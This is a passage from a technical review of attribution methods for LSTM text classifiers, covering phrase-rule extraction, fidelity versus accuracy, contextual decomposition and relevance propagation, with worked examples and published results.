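| great | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.94 | 0.2 | 1.22 |
| but | 0 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.00 |
| dull | −0.9 | −0.7 | 0.37 | −0.9 | 0.45 |
| Product | | | 0.546 | | 0.546 |

At "but", for example, the cell state falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so the cell-difference score is exp(tanh 0.4 − tanh 0.8) = exp(0.380 − 0.664), or about 0.75. The additive score is 1, because "but" adds nothing to the cell state.

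The additive score is more sensible for "great". Only a quarter of what "great" wrote is left at the end, so its score falls from 1.94 to 1.22. But the additive score attributes no effect to a word that acts only through a gate. The word "but" halved what "great" had written, which lowered the product by about 13 per cent. If the forget gate at "but" had been 1 instead of 0.5, with everything else unchanged, the final cell state would have been −0.5 and the product 0.630. Yet "but" gets the same additive score as a word that did nothing. Its effect shows up in the score of "great", which would otherwise have been 1.46.

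Both columns multiply to 0.546, so an exact total doesn't show which division is right. A product can be split into three factors in many ways, and each method follows a convention about which word's score should include the effect of forgetting. The cell-difference score assigns it to the word at which the forgetting happens, and the additive score assigns it to the word whose content is lost.

Both scores also depend on word order simply because tanh flattens as its input grows. If two words each add 1 to the cell state and nothing is forgotten, the first scores exp(tanh 1), or 2.14, and the second scores exp(tanh 2 − tanh 1), or 1.22.

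What an LSTM writes to its cell state at each word also depends on the words before it, through the previous hidden state. In "not good", an LSTM might write a negative value at "good" because "not" came before it. Both scores would attribute that whole value to "good". In 2018, Murdoch and two other colleagues developed contextual decomposition to try to separate such effects.

### Does accounting for forgetting help?

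*On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019) tested a closely related pair of scores on the network's own output. The simpler score used the change in the hidden state at each word, and the fuller one multiplied each word's contribution by the share that later steps kept. For LSTMs that share is approximate, because the hidden state does not exactly follow the cell state's update rule.

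Du and colleagues took 142 SST texts with two parts joined by "but", deleted the higher-scoring part of each, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. For the LSTM, the average fall was 0.318 when the score accounted for forgetting and 0.207 when it did not. The best of the four other methods they tried reached 0.253. This is fairly direct evidence that later forgetting matters, because the test compares the score with what the network does when the text is missing. The test is coarse, though, because there are only two parts to choose from. They did not use it on single words or short phrases, because deleting even an irrelevant word can change the output by breaking the grammar.

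A second test gave a weaker result. It measured how often a positive adjective received a higher score for the positive class than a negative adjective in the same text. Accounting for forgetting raised the LSTM's rate from 87.2 to 89.7 per cent on 78 SST texts, a difference of two texts, and left it unchanged at 83.8 per cent on 99 Yelp reviews.

Poerner and colleagues compared the additive score of Murdoch and Szlam with a wider range of methods. One test joined fragments of different documents and checked whether the highest-scoring word for the predicted class came from a fragment with that label. Based on all their experiments, they recommended three other methods. Two pass the class score backwards through the network, and the third fits a linear model to the network's responses to short pieces of the text. The additive score improved on the cell-difference score, but a year later it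 was not the best available way to score words.

### From word scores to a ranked list

Scoring every possible phrase would take too long, so Murdoch and Szlam first collected candidate phrases, which are runs of consecutive words that each score above 1.1 for one of the classes. The candidates were one to five words long.

They then scored each candidate over all its occurrences in a collection of texts. At each occurrence, they multiplied the scores of the phrase's words. For two classes, the phrase's score for class 1 is the ratio of two averages:

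$$S_1 = \frac{\text{average product of the word scores for class 1}}{\text{average product of the word scores for class 2}}$$

The score for class 2 is $1/S_1$. The phrase belongs to whichever class has the higher score, and that score sets its place in the list. Comparing the classes is necessary because a phrase that raises both class scores equally leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The choice of word score affects which phrases can enter the list. In the invented example, suppose that the same unit feeds a negative class with a weight of −1, so the scores for that class are the reciprocals of those in the table. With cell-difference scores, "but" gets 1.33 and "dull" gets 2.68, so "but dull" is a candidate, with a ratio of 12.6 in favour of the negative class. With additive scores, "but" stays at 1.00 and misses the threshold, which leaves only "dull", with a ratio of about 5.

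These are some of the top phrases that Murdoch and Szlam obtained with additive scores:

| Task | Class or question | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Positive | "hidden gem", "great food and great service", "love love love this place" |
| Yelp | Negative | "never go back there", "worst customer service ever", "not worth the money" |
| SST | Positive | "surprisingly funny", "riveting documentary", "the whole family" |
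| SST | Negative | "tries too hard to be", "fart jokes", "pretentious mess" |
| WikiMovies | Who wrote this film? | "written by" followed by a name |
| WikiMovies | Who acted in it? | "that stars" followed by a name |

The Yelp phrases are longer, which Murdoch and Szlam attribute to the larger dataset. Some phrases show that a word's score depends on its context. For "not worth the money" to be a candidate, even "the", which has no sentiment of its own, must have scored above 1.1 in at least one review.

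An average over occurrences can hide large differences between them, as it did in the tool RNNVis. Suppose a phrase has a product of 20 for class 1 in one review and 1 in nine others, with reciprocal values for class 2. Its ratio is 2.9/0.905, or about 3.2, although it made no difference in nine of the ten reviews. The published procedure also has no minimum number of occurrences, so a phrase that occurs once can rank high. This matters more for SST than for Yelp, because SST has a much smaller training set.

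Murdoch and Szlam took the fact that the phrases made sense as further support for the method. This support is weak, because a network may rely on things that no person would. Poerner and colleagues give an example from a collection of newsgroup posts in which the surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A network trained on this collection probably learns to treat the name as a sign of electronics. One of their explanation methods marked the name as relevant, but the human annotator did not. An explanation that left out "Kolstad" would look more sensible but describe the network less accurately.

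### Letting the first match decide

The rule classifier goes down the ranked list of phrases, searching the text for an exact match to each one. It returns the class of the first phrase it finds, so two words can determine the label of a 160-word review.

Murdoch and Szlam built three such classifiers for each task. Two used the scores described above, and the third used gradients, which measure how strongly the training loss responds to a small change in a word's vector. The figures are percentages of correct answers on the test data:

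| Classifier | Yelp | SST | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
| Rules from additive scores | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Rules from cell-difference scores | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Rules from gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy on Yelp. The additive rules achieve about four fifths of the LSTM's improvement over guessing, which is impressive for a classifier that stops at the first matching phrase.

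Murdoch and Szlam state that the additive rules equal or outperform the cell-difference rules, but on SST the additive rules did worse by 1.2 percentage points. That is about 22 of the 1,821 test sentences, so it could easily be chance. Accounting for forgetting therefore seems to have helped on Yelp and WikiMovies and made no clear difference on SST. Text length may explain this. Later forget gates have many more steps in which to erase a word's contribution in a Yelp review than in a single sentence, and Murdoch and Szlam noted that long reviews also offer more chances for a false positive.

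The low results for gradients are weak evidence about gradient methods in general. The earlier work that Murdoch and Szlam cite for this score uses the length of the gradient vector, which is never negative. The length shows how sensitive the network is to a word but not which class the word supports, and a rule has to name a class. In their adjective test, Du and colleagues later tried both the length and a signed score, the gradient multiplied by the word's vector. For the LSTM on SST, the length ranked the positive adjective higher in 42.3 per cent of texts, and the signed score did so in 80.8 per cent.

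### Questions about films

WikiMovies is a question-answering task with more than 100,000 questions about films. Each question is paired with relevant Wikipedia articles, and the answer is a name or other item in their text. Murdoch and Szlam used one LSTM to turn the question into a vector and attached that vector to every word of the article. A second LSTM then read the article and estimated the probability that each candidate item was the answer.

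They adapted the phrase search to keep only phrases that end at a candidate answer, and added a placeholder that matches any candidate. They also distinguished phrases at the start of an article from the same phrases elsewhere. The rule classifier looks for phrases that favour an answer and returns the candidate matched by the highest-ranked phrase.

The additive rules came within 5.8 percentage points of the LSTM, the smallest gap of the three tasks, and within two points of the best earlier system, a memory network that scored 76.2 per cent. A single phrase is better suited to this task than to sentiment. If an article contains "written by" and then a name, the rest of the article rarely changes the answer to who wrote the film, whereas the rest of a review often changes the verdict.

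The choice of score made a large difference for some types of question and almost none for others, which the totals don't show. When the question named a writer and asked for a film, all three sets of rules scored 88 or 89 per cent, and the LSTM scored 88. The answer to such a question is probably often the title at the start of the article, which almost any scoring method would find. When the question named a film and asked for its genre, the LSTM scored 72 per cent, the additive rules 65, the cell-difference rules 42 and the gradient rules 21.

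In one example, the question was who starred in *West Is West*, and the article ended with the words "it stars Aqib Khan". The words "it stars" and the actor's name stood out in the additive scores, while most other words scored 1. The cell-difference scores varied widely across the whole passage.

### Sensible phrases in the wrong sentence

Murdoch and Szlam published five SST sentences that the LSTM labelled correctly and the rules did not. In each of them, the matched phrase is one that a person might also have chosen:

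| Matched phrase | What the sentence goes on to do | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| "gets the job done" | Calls the film "a sleepy afternoon rental" | Negative |
| "is a great" | Praises the subject, then complains that Hollywood squandered it | Negative |
| "happy ending" | Calls the ending even less plausible than the rest | Negative |
| "witty dialogue" | Objects to the "baffling casual approach" to the dialogue of a classic | Negative |
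| "mess" | Describes the mess as gorgeous and mind-blowing | Positive |

They concluded that the LSTM had learned additional relationships that the phrases missed. That may be true, but these sentences don't establish it, because each contains other words that point to the correct label: "sleepy", "squandered", "less plausible", "baffling", "gorgeous". A classifier that only added up the evidence might get all five right without representing any relationship between the phrases.

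The LSTM may let "baffling" outweigh "witty dialogue", or it may treat "witty dialogue" differently because of what follows. The rule classifier can do neither, so its mistakes don't show which explanation is right. The five sentences were also selected from cases the LSTM got right, so they don't show how common each kind of failure is.

### What the gap measures

The additive rules scored 8.8 percentage points lower than the LSTM on Yelp. Ordinary linear classifiers show that this gap does not measure the part of the LSTM's skill that short phrases cannot express.

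In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) trained a linear classifier on Yelp n-grams that was 94.3 per cent accurate, against 95.4 per cent for their LSTM. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) quote an accuracy of 95.64 per cent for Zhang and colleagues' n-gram classifier, slightly higher than the 95.3 per cent of the LSTM from which the rules came. Even the single-word classifier from the same comparison, at 92.24 per cent, was much more accurate than the phrase rules.

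Like the rule list, these classifiers use only short runs of words. They differ mainly in that they use every n-gram they match in a review, and training sets all their weights together. Much of the 8.8-point loss may therefore come from classifying each review by a single phrase.

Suppose, for example, that a list contains "highly recommended" with a score of 12 for the positive class, and "not worth the money", "rude" and "cold" with scores of 9, 5 and 4 for the negative class. A customer writes that a friend highly recommended the restaurant, but that the food was cold, the waiter was rude and the meal was not worth the money. The first match is "highly recommended", so the rule classifier returns "positive". Multiplying the same scores within each class gives odds of 12 to 180, or 1 to 15, so the answer becomes "negative".

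Murdoch and Szlam did not report results for multiplying the scores of all matching phrases, which would have needed no new phrases. If this had raised accuracy from 86.5 to around 94 per cent, the phrase list would have been a much better summary than the published result suggests. If accuracy had barely changed, the problem would have been in the list, for example because it lacked important phrases or ranked unreliable ones too high.

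Missing phrases could matter more on SST, because its short sentences offer few chances of a match. Some of the errors on SST may be sentences that the list didn't cover. Murdoch and Szlam didn't report the share of examples that their rules covered, or specify what the classifier returns if no phrase matches. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a review of the wider field, calls this share completeness and lists it as a measure of a rule set's quality.

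The comparison with linear classifiers also gives a different result on SST. Murdoch and colleagues obtained 83.2 per cent with single-word counts and 87.2 per cent with an LSTM, while the better of the two main rule lists scored 77.4 per cent. Adding up single words would therefore close more than half of the gap between the rule list and the LSTM, leaving about four points. Some of the remainder probably reflects word order and context, which the word counts ignore. Some may come from the LSTM's word vectors, which Murdoch and colleagues took from a model trained on other text. Such vectors help with words that are rare in the training sentences.

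The 8.8 points cannot be used to estimate how much the Yelp LSTM relies on long-range context, because a linear classifier has similar accuracy. This similarity does not show that the LSTM works like a linear classifier.

### Accuracy is not fidelity

All the figures for the rule lists compare their answers with the correct labels. To learn whether the rules describe the LSTM, one would compare them with the LSTM's answers, including its mistakes. Zhou defines both measures. If $R(x)$ is the rules' answer for a text $x$, $N(x)$ the network's answer and $y(x)$ the correct label, then over a test set

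$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - P(R(x) \neq N(x)), \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - P(R(x) \neq y(x))$$

Accuracy and fidelity can conflict. When the network makes a mistake on a two-class task, the rules must either repeat it, which lowers their accuracy, or correct it, which lowers their fidelity. Zhou argues that someone who wants a readable classifier should care about accuracy and can ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network should do the opposite. For that second purpose, rules that are more accurate than the network are undesirable, because they don't show how it works.

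Du and colleagues' LSTM wrongly gave a sentence calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" a 99.97 per cent probability of being negative. The word "terribly" contributed most to this prediction. They found that it consistently counted against the positive class in other sentences too, much like "terrible". The rule "terribly means negative" therefore describes the network well, even though it gets this sentence wrong.

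Accuracy figures do set limits on fidelity. With two classes, the rules and the LSTM agree when both are right or both are wrong. Agreement is lowest if they never make a mistake on the same text, and highest if the texts that the LSTM gets wrong are all among those that the rules get wrong. Applying this to the published accuracies gives the following ranges:

| Rules | Possible fidelity on Yelp | Possible fidelity on SST |
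|---|---|---|
| Additive | 81.8–91.2% | 63.5–88.9% |
| Cell-difference | 76.5–85.9% | 64.7–90.1% |
| Gradient | 60.3–69.7% | 55.3–80.7% |

On Yelp, the gradient rules must be the least faithful, since their whole range is below the other two. The additive rules are probably more faithful than the cell-difference rules, but their ranges overlap. On SST, the accuracies don't determine how the three rank, because the LSTM makes more mistakes there and accuracy is a poorer substitute for fidelity. Murdoch and Szlam had the LSTM's predictions and could have reported how often the rules agreed with them.

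Later work on transformers compared phrase rules with the model itself. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, built rules that predict the next word from counts in the training data. Some of the rules skip or ignore certain words of the context. The best-fitting rule and the transformer agreed on the most likely next word in 79 per cent of the contexts tested from a collection of simple children's stories and 68 per cent of those from Wikipedia.

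But Nguyen picked the best-fitting rule for each context after seeing the transformer's prediction, from sets of up to 378 rules. He calls the result a description and not an explanation because it does not predict which rule will apply. Murdoch and Szlam's ranked list is tested more strictly in this respect, because it must select a phrase from the text without using the LSTM's prediction.

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to use rules to predict when individual features of GPT-2 small would be active. GPT-2 small is a transformer language model from 2019, and a feature is a direction in its internal values that a separate network has learned to detect. Their basic rule is a skip-gram, a pair of words with a gap of any length between them. For example, the pair "If … then" accounts for most of the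 behaviour of one feature in the first layer.

They measured precision, the share of the rules' positive predictions for which the feature was active, and recall, the share of active cases that the rules correctly predicted. Both measures compare the rules with the model, not with an outside label. They found that about 100 skip-gram rules described a majority of the features well, though the fit was generally worse in higher layers.

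Friedman and colleagues also looked for absence rules, in which one word suppresses the usual response to another. For example, a feature that promotes "English" after a Canadian city and "speaks" might not do so if the city is Montreal. More than a quarter of first-layer features had such a rule. A list of phrases like "witty dialogue" cannot express such an exception, and looking only at the texts that activate a feature most strongly would not reveal it either. Their own test compared the 100 texts with the highest activation for each feature with 100 texts in which the feature was completely inactive, so it could miss partly suppressed responses, which would appear as weak or intermediate activations.

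## Why one phrase at a time is not enough: measuring interactions, from 2018

A customer who writes that a restaurant "used to be my favorite" is complaining, even though "favorite" is a strongly positive word. Murdoch and colleagues took this phrase from a Yelp review and scored its words with four existing methods, including one that Murdoch and Szlam had developed for their phrase rules. In a linear classifier, "favorite" had a weight in the 93rd percentile, but the four methods consistently rated it neutral or highly negative.

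As with "witty dialogue" in the rule classifier's mistakes, the LSTM may have treated "favorite" itself as negative here, or "used to be" may have outweighed it. Neither the word scores nor a rule for the whole phrase can show which happened.

### One total, many ways to divide it

Suppose a network's positive-class score is 1 for "good", 0 for "not" and −1.5 for "not good". The interaction between the two words is the part of the phrase's score that their separate scores don't account for, which is −1.5 − 1 − 0 = −2.5.

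A method that gives each word a score, and requires the scores to add up to −1.5, has to include this −2.5 in the words' scores. It can add it all to "not", so that "not" scores −2.5 and "good" scores 1, add it all to "good", for scores of 0 and −1.5, or split it equally, for −1.25 and −0.25. As in the "great but dull" example, the total doesn't show which division is right, so a word's own contribution stays mixed with that of its neighbours. And if a phrase's score is defined as the sum of its words' scores, the interaction always comes out as zero.

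Leave-one-out avoids the sum by measuring what changes when a word is removed. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, replaced a word's vector with zeros and measured the relative change in the loss for the correct label. A word has positive importance if removing it raises the loss. The method can also remove whole phrases, but it measures each word or phrase with the rest of the text present. In the example above, removing "good" raises the score from −1.5 to 0, so "good" looks like a negative word.

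Some of the words that Li and colleagues studied had negative importance, meaning the network did better without them. In an SST sentence that called a film flat but praised a "revelatory" performance, removing "revelatory" cut the loss by 90 per cent. The word "happy" in "happy ending" also had negative importance, and the same phrase had misled Murdoch and Szlam's rule classifier. Negative importance helps to find mistakes, though the network may have handled the word sensibly but given it too much weight.

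Integrated gradients, another of the four methods, moves in small steps from a neutral input to the real text and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word along the way. The word scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the real text and the neutral input, so the method has the same problem with interactions. It also requires choosing a neutral input. Murdoch and colleagues used a row of full stops, after much experimentation and advice from the method's creators.

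### Splitting the memory in two

Their own method, contextual decomposition, scores a whole phrase at once. It runs the LSTM on the full text and splits both state vectors at every step:

$$c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t, \qquad h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

The $\beta$ parts come from the chosen phrase alone. The $\gamma$ parts contain everything else, including anything the phrase and its context produce together. All four start at zero. After the last word, the phrase's score for class $j$ is $W_j\beta_T$, which can be read like a weight in a linear classifier.

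The difficulty is in updating the two parts. The input to the forget gate, for example, is a sum of four terms:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f\beta_{t-1} + U_f\gamma_{t-1} + b_f)$$

The sigmoid of a sum isn't the sum of the sigmoids, so the method gives each term a share, written $L_\sigma$, such that the four shares add up to the gate's value:

$$f_t = L_\sigma(W_f x_t) + L_\sigma(U_f\beta_{t-1}) + L_\sigma(U_f\gamma_{t-1}) + L_\sigma(b_f)$$

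It does the same for the input gate and, with tanh, for the candidate.

Murdoch and Szlam had already divided a tanh among several terms by adding the terms one at a time and recording each change. That works for the words of a sentence, which have a natural order. The current word, the previous state and the bias do not, and the order affects the result. Contextual decomposition therefore averages over all possible orders. With two terms, the first gets

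$$L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\right]$$

For inputs of 1 and −2, the calculation is:

| Order | Share of the 1 | Share of the −2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 first | 0.762 | −1.523 | −0.762 |
| −2 first | 0.202 | −0.964 | −0.762 |
| Average | 0.482 | −1.244 | −0.762 |

The total is tanh(−1), as it should be. The input of 1 keeps a positive share even though the output is negative, which is the desired result for "favorite".

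This average is the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a group's winnings by averaging what each player adds over every possible order of joining. Calculating it directly for a 20-word sentence would involve more than a million subsets of words. Contextual decomposition applies it to one activation function at a time, with at most four terms and so at most 24 orders. This takes much less computation, but it only approximates the Shapley value of a phrase for the whole network. Murdoch and colleagues also made an exception for biases, which they always put first because this improved the results.

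### Which products belong to the phrase

The cell state's update multiplies the forget gate by the old cell state and the input gate by the candidate. Once each factor is a sum of shares, multiplying out gives a list of products, and the method has to assign each one to the phrase or to the remainder. Inside the phrase, the current word counts as part of the phrase, which leaves 15 products:

| Source of the gate's share | Old cell state, phrase's part | Old cell state, remainder | Candidate, phrase's share | Candidate, bias's share | Candidate, remainder's share |
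|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | Phrase | Remainder | Phrase | Phrase | Remainder |
| Bias | Phrase | Remainder | Phrase | Remainder | Remainder |
| Remainder | Remainder | Remainder | Remainder | Remainder | Remainder |

Five products go to the phrase. Any product that involves the context goes to the remainder, as does the product of two biases, which doesn't depend on the words. At steps outside the phrase, the current word counts as context.

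The "great but dull" example shows the difference. The additive score subtracted from the score of "great" the half of its 0.8 that the network forgot at "but". Suppose that the bias alone would set the forget gate to 0.9, that "but" lowers it by 0.4, and that nothing else affects it. For the phrase "great", contextual decomposition keeps 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and moves −0.4 × 0.8 = −0.32 to the remainder. "But" by itself gets 0 because it added nothing to the cell, and "great but" gets the 0.4 that is in the cell. The interaction between the two words is 0.4 − 0.72 − 0 = −0.32, which is the amount that the network forgot because of "but".

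These are parts of the cell state. To get the hidden state, the method splits the final tanh between the two parts and multiplies both by the whole output gate. Murdoch and colleagues found that splitting the output gate as well did not improve the results.

### Tests on reviews

They ran three main comparisons with the older methods. The first two columns of figures show how well each method's word scores correlate with the weights of a linear classifier. The last column covers SST reviews containing a long phrase, between a third and two thirds of the review, that people had labelled with the opposite sentiment to the whole. A good method should score the positive phrases higher than the negative ones. This is measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of scores, which is 1 if they separate completely in the right direction.

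| Method | Word weights, SST | Word weights, Yelp | Opposed phrases, SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × word vector | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Murdoch and Szlam's score | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |

(Murdoch and colleagues call the older score "cell decomposition", which is probably the additive score.)

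For single words, the new method is barely ahead of integrated gradients on SST and behind the older score on Yelp. The Yelp figures come from texts of at most 40 words, so they leave out the long reviews in which later forgetting should matter most.

The advantage is clearer for the opposed phrases. One SST review praises an actress and then complains that her choices are increasingly hard to understand. Only contextual decomposition marked the praise as positive. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87 per cent of the positive phrases, and the older score tended to rate the negative phrases higher than the positive ones. Integrated gradients, the older score and the gradient method all scored a phrase by adding up its word scores, and the result shows how this can fail when each word's score already reflects its context.

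The remaining comparison covered phrases like "used to be my favorite" throughout the Yelp data. Each phrase was strongly positive or negative, had at most five words, and contained a strong phrase of the opposite kind. The older methods gave the positive and negative inner phrases nearly identical distributions of scores, whereas contextual decomposition clearly separated them.

All these tests compare explanations with a standard from outside the LSTM. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, object that a linear classifier ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use, and that people who label a phrase by itself also ignore the rest of the sentence. If the LSTM treated "favorite" as negative after "used to be", a faithful method would do badly on these tests. Murdoch and colleagues defend the comparison with a linear model by arguing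 that the weights of an accurate one rank words sensibly by importance, so an LSTM's word scores should bear some relation to them. The comparison is a reasonable check for nonsensical scores, but it can't show whether a method that gets 0.758 is more faithful than one that gets 0.724.

### Negation as an interaction

Because contextual decomposition scores phrases directly, it can measure an interaction by subtraction. For a negated phrase, the interaction is

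$$\text{score(whole phrase)} - \text{score(negation)} - \text{score(negated part)}$$

Murdoch and colleagues searched the SST training data for phrases of fewer than ten words that began with a negation such as "not", "never" or "lacks". Some were positive overall, like "isn't a bad film", and others negative, like "isn't very interesting". The interaction scores for the positive phrases were clearly separated from those for the negative ones. The interactions were also large, at the outer edges of the distribution for all phrases of fewer than five words. Leave-one-out detected some of the same interactions, but its scores for the two groups overlapped around zero.

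This was the first good evidence that an LSTM sentiment classifier did more than add a negative score for "not" to a positive one for "interesting". If it had only added scores, the interactions would have been near zero. However, the evidence is a plot of distributions with no error rate. It shows the size and direction of the effect but not which units or weights produce it. Work from 2022 addressed that question by describing negation as a product of matrices.

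The method also yields a vector, $\beta_T$, for each word or phrase, and subtracting these vectors from one another gives a vector for each interaction. Murdoch and colleagues averaged the vectors over many sentences and looked for nearest neighbours. The neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", while the neighbours of "not entertaining" included "not funny" and "not engaging". The LSTM apparently combined different negations with different adjectives in similar ways, which a list of separate phrases would not show.

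### Passing the score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation was not among the methods in that comparison. It starts with the network's score for one class and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until each word has a share. Where a unit $j$ receives a weighted sum $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, its relevance $R_j$ goes to the inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

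The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by values near zero. The total stays the same from layer to layer, except for what $\epsilon$ and the biases absorb.

An LSTM also multiplies gates by content, which this formula does not cover. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) extended the method to these products by assigning all the relevance to the content and none to the gate. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, give two reasons for this rule. First, gates control the flow of information and are not information themselves. Second, a sigmoid never reaches zero, so only the content has to change to reach the nearest input at which the product is zero, and a first-order approximation from that point assigns no relevance to the gate. As with the additive score, a word like "but" gets no credit for its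 effect through a gate.

Arras and colleagues compared this method with contextual decomposition on a problem whose correct explanation is known. The network reads a sequence of numbers, two of which are marked, and has to add the marked numbers or subtract the second from the first. An LSTM with a single unit can do either. They trained 50 such networks for each task on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested them on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps, on which they were almost perfectly accurate. The relevance of each marked number should equal the number itself, with a minus sign for the second number in subtraction.

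| Method | Addition, first number | Subtraction, first number (ideal 1) | Subtraction, second number (ideal −1) | Subtraction, relevance on the two marked numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | above 0.999 | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98% |
| Leave-one-out | above 0.999 | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25% |
| Relevance propagation, gates get nothing | above 0.999 | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99% |
| Relevance propagation, gates get a proportional share | 0.008 | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15% |
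| Contextual decomposition | above 0.999 | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49% |

The first three columns of figures show average correlations between the relevance and the number. Contextual decomposition is almost perfect on addition but fails on subtraction, where the LSTM has to use its gates to record which number came first. Arras and colleagues suggest that the gates saturate, which makes the division into shares inaccurate. Leave-one-out may fail because the networks had never seen a sequence with only one marked number.

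Contextual decomposition can be partly defended. The second number gets its minus sign only because another number came before it, so the sign is an interaction with the context, and the method is designed to leave such interactions out of a word's score. To that extent, the test and the method are based on different ideas of what a score should measure. But this hardly explains the result for the first number, which needs no earlier number to get its plus sign.

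On real text, contextual decomposition did much better. Arras and colleagues took a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each sentence in both directions, and removed up to three words from SST sentences it had labelled correctly, starting with the words of highest relevance. They scaled the loss of accuracy so that removing random words scores 0 and removing the words chosen by leave-one-out scores 100. Relevance propagation scored 97 and contextual decomposition 92, against 66 for gradient × input. When they instead removed the words of lowest relevance from misclassified sentences, to see whether the network would then classify them correctly, the scores were 49, 36 and 31, in the same order. Leave-one-out also removes words, so the scale favours methods that resemble it, but the test does compare each method with the network's own behaviour.

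Their examples of negation also qualify the claim that word-level methods miss the positive word in a negative phrase. They averaged the relevance over 213 two-word phrases that combined a negation with a positive word and that the network had labelled negative. For the negative class, the negation had an average relevance of 2.5 and the positive word −1.4, so relevance propagation still treated words like "good" as positive. But the 2.5 combines the effect of "not" by itself with its effect on "good", and word scores cannot separate the two.

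### How much depends on the conventions

A phrase's $\beta$ still depends on the context, although it is meant to measure the phrase's contribution alone. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) traces this to the averaging over orders, since the formula for the phrase's share also contains the remainder. By the formula above, an input of 1 gets a share of 0.762 when the other input is 0, 0.482 when it is −2 and 0.396 when it is 2. The undivided output gate also makes $\beta$ depend on the context. If a later word lowers the gate from 0.9 to 0.1, the phrase's contribution through that unit falls to a ninth of what it was.

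Jin and colleagues proposed averaging over many contexts. Their simplest method replaces the ten words nearest to the phrase with samples from a language model. It does this 20 times, each time measuring how much the output changes when padding replaces the phrase. They also fed the phrase to the network by itself and recorded the score, which earlier work had neglected to do.

For an LSTM trained on SST sentences, they compared each method's phrase scores with human ratings of the same phrases. The correlation was 0.473 for contextual decomposition, 0.559 for feeding the phrase alone and 0.565 for the sampling method. When they compared word scores with the weights of a linear model, the correlations were 0.623, 0.680 and 0.723, in the same order. Feeding the phrase alone did worse than contextual decomposition on a third dataset, where the task was to identify relations such as "siblings"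 between people. These comparisons again rely on human labels and linear weights. Still, anyone who wants to know how an LSTM responds to "not good" in isolation can run it on those two words. The reason to use contextual decomposition must then be that it shows what the phrase does inside a real sentence, and its score there depends partly on the rest of the sentence.

The table of products is also a choice. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, point out that a subject determines whether a later verb is singular or plural, but the words in between determine when the network should use this information. The original rule assigns anything that passes through a gate controlled by those words to the remainder, so the subject loses credit for its own effect. They moved such products to the phrase when the phrase supplies the content and the context supplies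 only the gate. They also split the output gate, and averaged over all orders without putting the bias first, because always putting it first gives it a larger share.

They then tested how the choice of products affected their language model's accuracy in picking the right verb form. In sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun before the verb, such as "The boy near the cars", the full model was right 87.2 per cent of the time. With only the subject's contribution, under their revised rule, accuracy was 90.3 per cent. When they also excluded every product that involved a gate's bias, it fell to 60.5 per cent. For plural subjects with a singular noun before the verb, accuracy was 100 per cent with or without those products. They concluded that the singular was the network's default, stored partly in its biases, and that the network needed evidence from the subject only to choose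 a plural.

The best reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that if several assignments are reasonable, one can compare them, and the differences may be informative. But "the contribution of the subject" then has no single value until someone specifies which products count, and scores from papers that used different rules aren't comparable.

### From phrases to trees

Even a short text contains too many interactions to list. In *Inducing Grammar from Long Short-Term Memory Networks by Shapley Decomposition*, Zhang and Nie (2020) multiplied out an LSTM's equations without the biases and counted the distinct terms. They found 1 term after the first word, 12 after the second and 3,211 after the third.

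*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) therefore builds a search procedure on top of contextual decomposition. The procedure scores every word and selects the highest-scoring ones. It then tries extending each selected group by one neighbouring word, ranks the extensions by how much they change the group's score, and repeats until it has included the whole sentence. This produces a hierarchy with a score at each level. In the paper's illustration, "very" and "good" form a very positive phrase, which "not" then turns negative.

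In one SST example, the LSTM wrongly labelled a review as positive. The hierarchy gave a positive score to a phrase about "a great ensemble cast" and a negative score to a longer phrase saying that the cast could not lift the film out of the ordinary. Both scores were sensible, and the mistake appeared only where the two phrases were combined, which a list of word scores would not have shown.

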